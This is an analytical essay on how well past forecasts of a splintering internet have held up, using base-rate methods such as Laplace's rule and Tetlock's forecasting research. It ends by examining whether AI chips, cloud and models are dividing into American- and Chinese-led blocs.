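The observed rate is zero, but a split is still possible. Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, is the standard way to avoid estimating the chance as zero. It assumes that the chance of a split, p, is unknown but the same every year, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible at the start. Each year without a split makes high values less plausible. After N such years, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ᴺ, and the average of p is 1/(N + 2).

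With 25 quiet years, the chance of a split next year is 1/27, or 3.7%. If that year is quiet too, the chance for the following year falls to 1/28, and so on. The chance of ten more quiet years is

26/27 × 27/28 × … × 35/36 = 26/36 = 72.2%

because everything in between cancels out. The chance of a split within ten years is the remaining **27.8%**.

The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts from a different idea of ignorance. It gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Its appeal is that it gives the same results whether someone works with probabilities or with odds, which Laplace's starting point does not. After N quiet years, the average of p is 0.5/(N + 1), so next year's chance is 0.5/26, or 1.9%. The chance of ten more quiet years is

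25.5/26 × 26.5/27 × … × 34.5/35 = 84.6%

and the chance of a split is **15.4%**, a little over half of Laplace's figure. The data are identical in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what each method assumed before looking at them.

### Why 25 years decide so little

Twenty-five quiet years rule out little except very high risks. A run that long would happen 98% of the time if the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, and 78% of the time if it were 1 in 100. The record barely distinguishes between these two risks, although the first implies about a 1% chance over the next decade and the second about 10%. Even a risk of 5% a year, which implies a 40% chance over the next decade, would produce 25 quiet years more than a quarter of the time.

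The starting assumption therefore largely determines the estimate, and Laplace's is an odd one here. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule gives an event a 50% chance in its first year, which usually makes unprecedented events look too likely. It proposes choosing a more sensible first-year chance, based on comparable cases or common sense, and then updating in the same way. The table applies this method to routing, starting in 2001.

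| Starting assumption | Chance of a split in the first year | Chance it gave to 25 quiet years | Chance of a split in the next ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 4% | 28% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 66% | 12% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5% | 89% | 4% |

Someone who held Laplace's assumption in 2001 would have been 96% sure that routing would split by now. Even the gloomier forecasters would have found that extreme, so the 28% is best read as an upper limit for people who think the next ten years will resemble the last 25.

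The unit of time also affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who study the same quiet decade. One counts it as a single trial and the other as ten yearly trials, so they get different chances of an earthquake in the next decade. The paper's corrected formula puts the chance of no event in the next t years, after T quiet ones, at 1/(1 + t/T). For routing that is 1/1.4, so the chance of a split is 28.6%. Counting in five-year periods would have given 25%, so the choice of unit isn't a serious problem here.

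The starting date matters more. Laplace's rule gives 24% if we count from 1996, when Barlow wrote his declaration. But a split arguably became a real possibility only in 2019, when Russia's sovereign internet law took effect. Counting from then leaves seven years without a split and gives 56%.

### Counting countries as well as years

Counting each country separately seems to give a longer record. About 190 countries over 25 years make 4,750 country-years, and no connected country left the internet for good in that time. By Laplace's rule, the chance that a particular country leaves in the next ten years is 10/4,761, or about 0.2%.

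That is much lower than 28%, but it is the chance that one particular country leaves. There are 190 countries that could leave, and the same rule puts the chance that at least one does at 1,900/6,651, or 28.6%. This is about the same as before, so splitting the quiet years by country added no information.

The 0.2% also depends on which countries are counted. Tetlock and colleagues warn that including countries that were never candidates, such as Iceland and Fiji in a count of likely nuclear powers, can easily shrink a base rate. They counted only plausible candidates and found that 9 of 40 possible border changes (23%) and 5 of 42 possible changes in nuclear status (12%) happened within 25 years. If only five governments had seriously wanted to leave the internet, there would be 125 country-years, and each government's chance of leaving over the next decade would be about 7%.

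The larger mistake is to treat countries' decisions as independent, because countries that split into blocs move together. If two countries each have about a 0.2% chance of leaving and decide independently, the chance that both leave is about 1 in 230,000. If one would follow the other, the chance is close to 0.2%, which is hundreds of times higher.

There are good reasons to expect that countries' decisions to leave the global internet aren't independent. One war or one round of sanctions can push several governments at once. Governments also copy each other's laws and buy the same filtering equipment. Leaving is less disruptive when others leave too, since a country that goes with its main trading partners keeps its connection to them. Years aren't independent either, because a government that has spent seven years installing central controls still has them in the eighth. Thousands of country-years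 without an exit therefore provide far less evidence than thousands of independent trials would, and nobody knows how much less.

### Four reasons to distrust the numbers

The sample is tiny. If forecasters were right half the time, four forecasts would still all be wrong one time in 16, so a strict score of 0 of 4 is weak evidence that forecasters do worse than that. The sample is also skewed towards bold forecasts, because people remember and quote them. An official's 2010 forecast that the internet would probably get by without breaking up is unlikely to have been included.

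The eleven forecasts also overlap, sharing roughly four ideas: platforms become national, the world divides in two, states build their own networks, and the technical core holds together. Several authors had read each other's work or were reacting to the same events, such as the Snowden leaks and the trade war. When one idea turns out right or wrong, several forecasts do too.

When a forecast is worded vaguely, its score can depend on the scorer's own views. Another scorer could reasonably move the verdicts on Bego's platform forecast and The Economist's briefing by one step each. Only four forecasts have come due, so a one-step change in either verdict would change the overall result a lot.

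Finally, some warnings may have prevented the splits they predicted, which would put those forecasts in the "did not" column. This probably doesn't explain the two outright failures, since there is no sign that governments stayed connected because of Kaspersky or Bego. But it could affect the base rate. For example, RIPE NCC turned down Ukraine's request to withdraw Russian addresses at a time when many people were warning about fragmentation.

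Tetlock and colleagues dealt with near misses by rescoring their forecasts as if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon, the one close call they thought plausible enough to test this way. In the same test here, if RIPE NCC had agreed and routing had split, the record would be one event in 25 years instead of none, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of an event in the next ten years at 48% instead of 28%.

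## What mistakes did the forecasters share?

Forecasters who expected the internet to break up and those who expected it to stay open both mistakenly drew conclusions about the whole internet from a single layer. Some saw governments blocking websites and concluded that the underlying network would split too, while others saw the network holding together and concluded that governments would fail to control what people read on it.

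The forecasts of a split also went wrong in more specific ways. Eleven forecasts are too few to show how common each mistake is, and several authors who made one of these mistakes avoided another.

### Layers and plans

Hawkins claimed in June 2026 that the internet was already breaking up because states were building and controlling their own infrastructure. But a country can own its cables and data centres and still exchange traffic with everyone else, and routing and domain names still worked worldwide when he wrote.

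Bego was more careful in 2017. Although China had already replaced most foreign platforms, she argued that it was not an internet island, because it had not built separate infrastructure.

Her forecast that countries would leave the internet failed for a different reason. She gave too much weight to plans, such as Brazil's proposed cable to Europe and the idea of a German-only network. Neither country left, and the cable would only have given Brazil one more link to the rest of the world. Governments will always announce many more national systems than they build, because an announcement costs almost nothing and a system can cost as much as China's home-grown 3G network did.

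Kohler avoided this mistake with New IP, a Huawei proposal that other writers treated as the start of a second internet. He considered who would adopt it and concluded, correctly so far, that it was unlikely to spread beyond specific uses.

### Crises and reversals

In 2013, the year of the Snowden leaks, Kaspersky predicted that fragmentation would "de-globalize" the world. The leaks had lasting effects on law, but international link capacity kept growing. Mueller, writing four years after the leaks, still expected the common protocols to survive, and they have.

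Some crises do cause lasting changes. Russia's wartime blocks on Facebook and Instagram have been in place since 2022, and it has blocked more services since. But when two large American carriers left in the month those blocks began, Russia's connections barely changed. This is probably because Russia had VK as a substitute for Facebook but had no substitute for the global routing system. A forecaster who sees a crisis should therefore ask which layers have a substitute ready.

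*The Splinternet* shows how easy it is to overlook reversals. It argued in 2021 that balkanization was "already far along", citing bans on Chinese apps among its examples. Yet courts had blocked Trump's orders against TikTok and WeChat, and Biden withdrew them that year. China also postponed its Wi-Fi rule, retired its 3G standard and loosened its controls on data exports. The Economist had said in 2010 that the trend might reverse if governments came to value a freer internet.

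### Two blocs or a patchwork

Schmidt's forecast of two internets isn't due yet, but most of the restrictions since 2018 don't fit it. A government can block Facebook without adopting WeChat, as Russia did when it pushed its people towards VK and Max. Hawkins did better on this point because he described China, Russia, India and the United States each going its own way.

In 2011, Stowe Boyd similarly expected China, India, Malaysia and Brazil to create their own software communities, and different regions to follow "very different principles and principals". When Vogels and colleagues asked him nine years later how confident he had been, he said he had believed in his story, but that thinking about the future was "more like science fiction than drawing a flowchart". One accurate forecast made this way is weak evidence that his next will be accurate.

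### No deadline and no test

Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test" for forecasting questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Schmidt's forecast fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask which kind of split he meant. No other forecast in the register passes either. The statement from the 2005–06 survey that information would "completely" blur national boundaries by 2020 comes much closer, which is why it could be scored.

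Forecasts with a date and a test can still be hard to score, because the words in them can change meaning. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated technology predictions, most of them saying "no earlier than" a given year. When he reviewed them in the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he found that some of the words had changed meaning. A "flying car" had been a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but by 2026 people used the term for electric helicopters without wheels. "Driverless" taxis had turned out to have remote staff who could step in, so he relaxed his test to count them.

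The meaning of "splinternet" has shifted from privately owned networks to national ones. A forecast of separate internets should define its terms as well as give a date.

Brooks's table also shows that "no earlier than" predictions are hard to get wrong. He now thinks he was wildly optimistic about people reaching Mars, yet he expects to mark those predictions as correct, since they require only that the predicted events don't happen before 2032 and 2036. Mueller's forecast has the same advantage.

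### The people who expected openness to win

Barlow thought in 1996 that border controls on information might work "for a small time". Thirty years later, two of the seven countries he named, China and Russia, block most of the big American platforms. Clinton thought connecting more people would defeat censorship in China. The number of people online there grew enormously, but China's own social networks and video services have been separate from foreign ones for 17 years.

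The experts that Pew and Elon surveyed did only a little better. On all five questions about fragmentation, the majority chose the more open outcome. Two of those outcomes clearly did not happen. Vogels and colleagues judged that a third, in which the world would hold Western technology firms to norms on protecting citizens, had not happened either. Whether the other two happened is debatable.

The optimists seem to have missed two things. The first was that censorship can work without being complete. Clinton's image of nailing Jell-O to a wall suggests that a filter fails if anything gets past it. In Pew Research Center's 2014 survey, the telecoms journalist Dave Burstein expected governments to block more, and he thought there would usually be ways around it "but most people won't bother". A filter that stops most people most of the time is enough to give domestic services their users.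 The second thing they missed was that governments could block foreign platforms and still make money from domestic ones. An engineer in the same survey expected access to keep improving because governments and industry would make money from it, which would "trump all other concerns".

The optimists also underestimated how many people wanted local content and services. In the 2005–06 survey, 57% of respondents rejected the idea that English would become so indispensable online that it would displace other languages. David Clark, who was one of them, explained in 2020 that it was much easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English. He had also expected people to resist American dominance of the internet. Demand for local services made it easier for governments to block foreign ones, because many users already preferred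 a domestic service or would accept one.

Jamais Cascio thought futurists had mistakenly seen the internet as a way to get information, when most people used it to interact. He also said he had "entirely missed" its effect on emotion. This helps explain why the strength of nationalist voices online surprised him.

It's hard to say which side was more wrong, but the optimists' mistake affected more people. They failed to foresee restrictions that now limit what hundreds of millions of people can open every day. The pessimists predicted a break in routing and names, which hasn't happened permanently in any connected country.

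### Do forecasters in other fields make the same mistakes?

The best-known study of expert forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in a work of the same title, Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold steady or gain at the next election.

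Tetlock's study showed that experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or a simple extrapolation of past rates for things like changes of leader and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues say it did not show that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, though people often summarise it that way. Most of the questions covered five years or less, so the study didn't settle whether longer forecasts are possible.

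Their study of nuclear weapons and borders tested forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. Its 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 spent about a minute on each country. The table pools their forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. Lower Brier scores are better.

| | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
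| Wrong when they put the chance above 50% | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Wrong when they put the chance below 50% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons raised false alarms half as often as other people did, so an expert's warning can be worth more than a generalist's. Specialists on borders had no such advantage. This is discouraging for internet forecasts, because whether a country walls off its internet is probably more like a question about borders than one about nuclear weapons.

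The errors also went in different directions. On average, forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few changes to borders, though the second error was only clear in the five-year forecasts. The people in the register expected too much division in routing, while the optimists expected too little in platforms. So experts do not consistently exaggerate change, and a forecast can't be corrected just by lowering the predicted chance of change.

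Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance over T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. A 2% yearly risk becomes 18% over 10 years and 33% over 20. Most people who gave an event a chance of 10% or more over five years raised it by less than this formula implies for longer periods. A forecast without a deadline is worse, because the reader can't tell whether "likely" refers to 10 years or 20.

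More recent results come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It asked 169 people, both experts and "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported in September 2025 on the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled:

- Superforecasters had given AI systems a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%.
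- Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.
- Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.
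- Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on risks to 2100.

The last result is a reason not to trust a forecaster's long-range predictions just because their short-range ones were good. The result for the no-change rule matches the internet record, in which forecasts of continuity have done best so far.

Luu, an engineer, graded the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022. Ray Kurzweil, who claimed 86% accuracy, scored 7%, Patrick Dixon 10% and Michio Kaku 3%, all far below the half that Arb Research gave Isaac Asimov. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, and *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* favors evaluating the track records quite differently. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions.

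Luu's description of how futurists go wrong is more useful than his percentages. The poor predictors applied one or two big ideas to every subject and never seriously reviewed their earlier mistakes. Alvin Toffler tended to predict that a trend would continue just as it was about to stop. These are the same mistakes as treating a crisis as a permanent change and ignoring reversals.

Most of the internet forecasters' mistakes are therefore common in other fields too. Even confusing the layers has a parallel in trade, where people mistake the decline in business between the United States and China for a decline in globalization, although total world trade has reached a record. None of these studies tested whether people tend to see two blocs where there are many small divisions, so it is unclear whether that mistake is common elsewhere.

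### Can a warning succeed by being wrong?

Many people in the register could reply that they were warning of fragmentation to help prevent it. The Economist wrote of "a danger" and Guterres of a "possibility". If governments listened and the internet held together, a forecast could have been wrong because the warning worked.

Warning of an unlikely disaster can be reasonable. In 1997 specialists on nuclear weapons gave a nuclear attack within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the other forecasters gave it 13%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had come by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Someone who always dismisses a rare event will seem right until it happens. This supports giving a disaster a 5% chance, but it doesn't excuse saying that it will happen, as Kaspersky did.

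The defence also needs limits, because otherwise no warning could ever be proved wrong. It should count only if someone was about to take a step that would have divided a layer, and then dropped the plan at least partly because of the warning.

The best example comes from the United States in 2011, when the Senate was considering the PROTECT IP Act, a bill against online piracy. The bill would have let the Justice Department, with a court order, make internet providers stop looking up the names of pirate sites and send users to a notice instead. Five specialists in the domain name system explained what would go wrong in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011).

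Engineers were then introducing DNSSEC, which uses digital signatures to let a browser check that an answer came from the owner of a name. A redirect to a government notice comes from someone else, so a browser using DNSSEC would have to reject it. If the provider refused to answer, the browser couldn't tell a court order from an attack. Users could also get around the filter by changing one setting, and pirate sites could change it for them, which would send all their lookups to servers that criminals might run. The engineers warned that filtering would threaten universal naming, which makes the internet "a single, unified, global communications network".

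They sent the paper to Senate leaders that May, according to Krebs on Security (2011), and one of them wrote on CircleID (2011) in October that they had repeated the warning in a letter to both chambers. On 13 January 2012 Lamar Smith, sponsor of the similar House bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), said that "after consultation with industry groups across the country" he would remove its DNS blocking (House Judiciary Committee, *Smith to Remove DNS Blocking from SOPA*, 2012).

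The White House objected to DNS filtering at the same time, for reasons that closely followed those in the engineers' paper. It said in a statement, quoted in E Pluribus Unum's *Rep. Smith pulls DNS provision from SOPA, Rep Issa postpones hearing*, that such laws would drive users to "dangerous, unreliable DNS servers" and put DNSSEC at risk.

The engineers' warning probably contributed to Smith's decision to drop DNS blocking from his bill, but it wasn't the only cause. The warning came first, and White House officials repeated its arguments. The engineers' paper was about the Senate bill, but Smith's bill had the same kind of DNS blocking. The Mary Sue's *DNS Blocking Provisions of SOPA Dropped, Signs of Reluctance Grow in Washington* quotes lawmakers who had heard worries about lawsuits and free speech as well as about "damaging the integrity of the Internet".

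It prevented a restriction, though, not a split. American internet providers would have returned false DNS answers for a list of pirate sites, much as Chinese filters do for a far longer list of sites, and the domain names would have worked again as soon as the law was repealed.

A second case is weaker. In April 2022 the US Treasury issued OFAC's *General License No. 25*, which exempted telecommunications and some internet services from its sanctions on Russia. Access Now called this a "direct response" to the letter it had organised with the Wikimedia Foundation, but that is the campaigners' own account of their influence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press also saw the licence as an attempt to keep Russians connected. The licence made it legal to keep supplying these American services, but it couldn't stop Russia from blocking them.

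ICANN's refusal to remove Russia's domains isn't a clear case of warnings changing the outcome either. Its chief executive said that its policies didn't allow the removal, which would have been true without any warnings.

Neither of the outright failures in the register meets the conditions. Kaspersky and Bego described a general trend without naming a decision that someone could reverse. The engineers named a particular bill, the provision in it and how it would do harm. That made their warning easier to act on, and makes it possible to check years later whether anyone did.

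## How divided is AI, and what do forecasts of blocs claim?

Forecasts of a divided AI resemble earlier forecasts of a divided internet, and most of them again leave out a deadline. Four forecasts from 2026 cover most of the range. Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026), writing for Boston Consulting Group in *The Great Divide*, think countries and companies may soon have to choose between American and Chinese technology. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects many countries to depend on AI platforms built for their own region. In a column for Caixin Global, the economist Alicia García-Herrero expects hardware to divide but models to keep moving between the two sides. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times predicts in *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026) that the American attempt to divide AI will fail.

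| Forecast | Claim | Layer | Deadline | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues, June | Countries and companies may have to choose sides | All | None ("sooner than they think") | Their firm sells advice on how to prepare |
| Gartner, January | 35% of countries are locked into region-specific AI platforms | Models and infrastructure | 2027 | It sells research on the subject |
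| García-Herrero in Caixin Global | Hardware splits but models don't | Chips and infrastructure | None | She works for a bank and a think tank, and wants other countries to cooperate |
| Global Times, August | The American attempt to divide AI fails | All | None | The Chinese state owns it |

None of the four comes with a probability.

### What the forecasts claim

Lang and colleagues divide AI into chips, cloud, models and applications, and argue that the American and Chinese versions are growing less compatible. In 2024 their firm found that countries and companies could still mix the two. They now think that mixing is almost impossible inside the United States and China and is starting to get harder elsewhere. These claims describe the present. Their forecast uses the phrase "may have to choose sides sooner than they think", which is so hedged that no event could prove it wrong.

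Their reasons for expecting other countries to follow China resemble Eric Schmidt's in 2018. China is the main trading partner of 78 countries in the Global South, and its companies have built, financed or now operate more than a third of Africa's commercial ports. A government that already depends on China for loans and ports might plausibly choose Chinese AI because it is the easiest option. But Chinese trade was already large when Habib and colleagues measured who hosts the web, and American companies were still the leading hosts in nearly every country.

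The article's practical advice assumes a milder outcome than its title suggests. Lang and colleagues advise executives to contract with more than one model provider, build software that can switch between models, and pair a closed American model with an open-weight one they run themselves. These steps are useful only while customers can buy from both sides, and Lang and colleagues concede that some would stop working in a fully divided world.

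Gartner predicts that the share of countries "locked into" region-specific platforms will rise from 5% to 35% by 2027. Among the 193 members of the United Nations, that would mean going from about 10 countries to about 68 in less than two years. The figures are precise, but nobody outside Gartner can track the count because its announcement doesn't name the first 10 countries or define being locked in. "By 2027" could also mean the start or the end of that year.

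Gartner is also predicting regional platforms rather than two blocs. It argues that governments want alternatives to the closed American model, and that regional language models do better than global ones at tasks such as education and legal compliance, especially outside English. If every region built its own platform, Gartner would be right and a forecast of two blocs would be wrong. Gartner adds that a country building its own full set of AI technology will have to spend at least 1% of its GDP on AI infrastructure by 2029, which is a reason to doubt that 68 countries will do it.

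García-Herrero's forecast is the easiest of the four to test, because she says which layer will divide. She expects two chip industries with separate standards and duplicated infrastructure, and software that still flows between them. Governments can count chips and block their shipment, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. She thinks this partial split would be the worst of both outcomes, since everyone would pay for duplicate hardware and neither side would get the security it wanted. She and Dutta wrote *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement*, which lists her as chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the bank Natixis and senior fellow at the think tank Bruegel, and calls for cooperation among countries that cannot rival either power alone.

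The Global Times commentary calls the American policy "dead" because it asks every country to act against its own interests. Manufacturing countries would lose efficiency by giving up China and the most advanced computing power by giving up the United States, so the commentary expects them to dilute the policy, work around it or obey it only in words. But it also predicts that American pressure will help an independent, Chinese-led ecosystem mature and that the American alliance will end up closed and isolated. It cites the Tiangong space station, which China built after being excluded from the International Space Station. So the commentary still predicts a split, which it expects the United States to lose.

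By November, Chinese state media were calling the American effort a blockade. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose American companies customers. The Chinese government has an interest in this view because it runs the rival organisation.

### Two organisations, with overlapping ambitions

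Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on spreading the use of AI.

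The European Union is among the 25. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) announced in June that the EU had joined, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that France at first opposed it. Brookings also thinks that, despite growing distrust of the United States, governments fall back on frameworks convened in Washington because they haven't built their own.

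The declaration is not binding. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, treats the initiative largely as a frame for policies already under way. In its reading, the American government cares more about keeping its lead and widening its markets than about slowing its competitors.

A smaller group went further in November 2026 with the San Francisco Declaration. According to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the ten signatories were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. No EU government signed. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the ten agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according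 to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

China's organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) also lists Brazil. On 9 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported.

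Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal international body, with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims are general, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and China says it will concentrate on practical help for developing countries. António Guterres, who warned the UN in 2019 of a "Great Fracture" between the United States and China, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative and saying every nation needs a seat at the table.

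Neither organisation is an AI bloc yet. Pax Silica comes closer because its members include the countries that make the most advanced chipmaking equipment and memory. WAICO's members have not agreed to limit American suppliers.

### Can a country join both?

Until the summer of 2026, the United States did not seem to require members of Pax Silica to choose between it and China. In January, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, rejected the idea of a purity test for members, according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). In May, the Trump administration assured Singapore that joining did not require it to choose between the two powers, according to Caixin Global's summary of García-Herrero's column.

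That changed after China founded WAICO. On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling the countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not belong to both camps, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The State Department later gave the Associated Press a slightly softer version of the rule, in a report that Fortune published as *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The department said a country can't be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence".

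"Substantively" is open to interpretation. Signing the WAICO agreement might be enough, or it might take a Chinese-built data centre. The State Department can decide case by case, so it can make the threat without having to carry it out.

Kazakhstan is a test case for forecasts of AI blocs. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and was in Shanghai three weeks later for the founding of WAICO. The United States and China both want Kazakhstan on their side because it has cheap electricity and minerals needed for AI hardware. Its government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to build a "data center valley". Local officials say that Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" and called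 the country's position "very precarious".

Kazakhstan was still in both when that report appeared in late October. But it is a rare case, and the report quotes experts who think countries are losing the freedom to choose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two powers treat these countries so differently because the United States already has a network of allies, while China has to court outsiders to build a coalition. That gives the countries in between some bargaining power.

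Singapore has more to lose. García-Herrero argues that a ban on Chinese models would hollow out its economy and wouldn't work, because people could still download them. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded GZERO Media, likes Pax Silica but doubts that the United States should make countries choose. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), he asks why a government would bet on Trump's policies when they might not last. Forecasters of internet blocs often did not consider whether the policies behind their predictions would last.

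### The level of each layer

Membership lists show what governments have promised, but whether AI is divided depends on what people can buy and run. The answer is very different for the two powers than for everyone else.

| Layer | Between the United States and China | In most other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Restricted by both governments | Common, with limits on some buyers |
| Cloud | Restricted, with almost no overlap | Common |
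| Models | Restricted for closed models, common for open-weight ones | Common |
| Applications | Separate in China | Common |
| Rules | Restricted | Restricted |

People usually mean the second column when they call AI divided. A forecast of blocs would have to come true in the third column, because a bloc needs more than one country.

### Chips

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory used with almost every AI processor). It has recently allowed more high-end chips through, but China has barred ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, from using them and now requires state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Lang and colleagues read this as a bet that forcing Chinese firms to rely on Huawei's Ascend chips will speed up China's own industry.

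The bet has had some success. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4, a model optimised to run on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had still done at least part of the training on Nvidia chips. So China can serve users on its own hardware before it can fully replace foreign hardware for training.

Software adds a second barrier. Most AI programs use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei has its own, called CANN. Developers would have to rewrite most working code to switch. By the test used for the internet, this comes close to separation. But engineers do rewrite code, and a model's weights can then run on either kind of chip. Bruegel's *Stack battles* argues that the contest is moving from designing the best chips to controlling everything built around them, including software, and CUDA is the clearest example.

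The United States has eight times as much computing power suited to AI as China, according to an Exponential View estimate cited by Lang and colleagues. The gap is smaller when all data centres are counted, with 31 gigawatts of capacity in China and more than 50 in the United States, but most of China's capacity isn't built for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

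A Chinese-led bloc would need a supplier with enough chips to export to dozens of countries, and Huawei probably can't yet meet demand at home. For now, a government that wants to build a large AI data centre has to rely mostly on American chip designs, even if it has signed agreements in Shanghai. Lang and colleagues think cheap Chinese models running on cheap Chinese chips could become an attractive package, but their figures don't show that countries are already buying it.

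China also still depends on foreign tools to design and make advanced chips. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) estimate that it is 5 to 10 years away from having its own version of the software engineers use to design these chips and of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the key supplier of those machines. If the estimate is right, China cannot have its own complete leading-edge chip industry before 2031, and perhaps not before 2036.

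Natalucci and Rebucci also stress that China is indispensable in ways that limit how far the United States can push it out. The American side depends on Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the most advanced processors, and on South Korea, which supplies roughly 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica only as an observer. An American chip bloc would therefore need allies to give up sales to China for as long as it lasted. García-Herrero thinks the EU is handing over its leverage from ASML for almost nothing in return.

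Trade in chips between the two powers is restricted, and chips have moved further towards separation than models have. The evidence on chips favours her forecast, but it hasn't come true, because Chinese firms still train on Nvidia's chips and Chinese factories still need foreign equipment.

### Cloud

Most companies rent computing power instead of buying chips, so their cloud provider often determines which side's hardware they use. Domestic providers dominate in both the United States and China, where foreign ones have a negligible share. Customer preference may explain part of that. Because a small market share doesn't prove that foreign providers are banned, the cloud layer counts as restricted between the two countries, not separate.

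Some multinational companies already use different AI systems in China and elsewhere. Apple works with Alibaba for the AI features on its phones in China and with OpenAI in other markets. Lang and colleagues call such arrangements an "existential imperative" for foreign firms in China. The phrase is strong, but Apple is a good example because it had clear commercial reasons to use one supplier everywhere.

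In other countries the question is mostly how far to depend on American firms. The largest American technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, compared with $63 billion in China. The EU has responded with InvestAI, a programme to put €200 billion into AI over several years, along with 19 shared supercomputing centres. Lang and colleagues expect the large American firms to spend over $800 billion in 2026 alone, more than three times the whole EU programme.

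The Gulf states want to become international computing hubs. The United Arab Emirates is working with American partners to build a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain is working with Nvidia on data centres of hundreds of megawatts. Both countries would be natural customers for a Chinese alternative, but in the deals so far they have bought American technology.

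Countries outside the United States and China therefore share a common cloud, though one that depends heavily on American providers. Almost anyone can rent American computing capacity, but the American government might one day stop them. Europe's push for "sovereign" computing is a hedge against that risk more than against China.

### Models

Models are the least divided layer of AI because Chinese developers give away the weights of most of their leading models. In late 2025, Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads.

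Downloads are a crude measure of use, though. One downloaded copy may serve a million people or none, automated software downloads the same model repeatedly, and totals include copies downloaded in China. Paid use shows a different pattern. India is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week. Chinese models therefore seem to have spread among developers who want to run their own, while American firms still have very large numbers of ordinary users.

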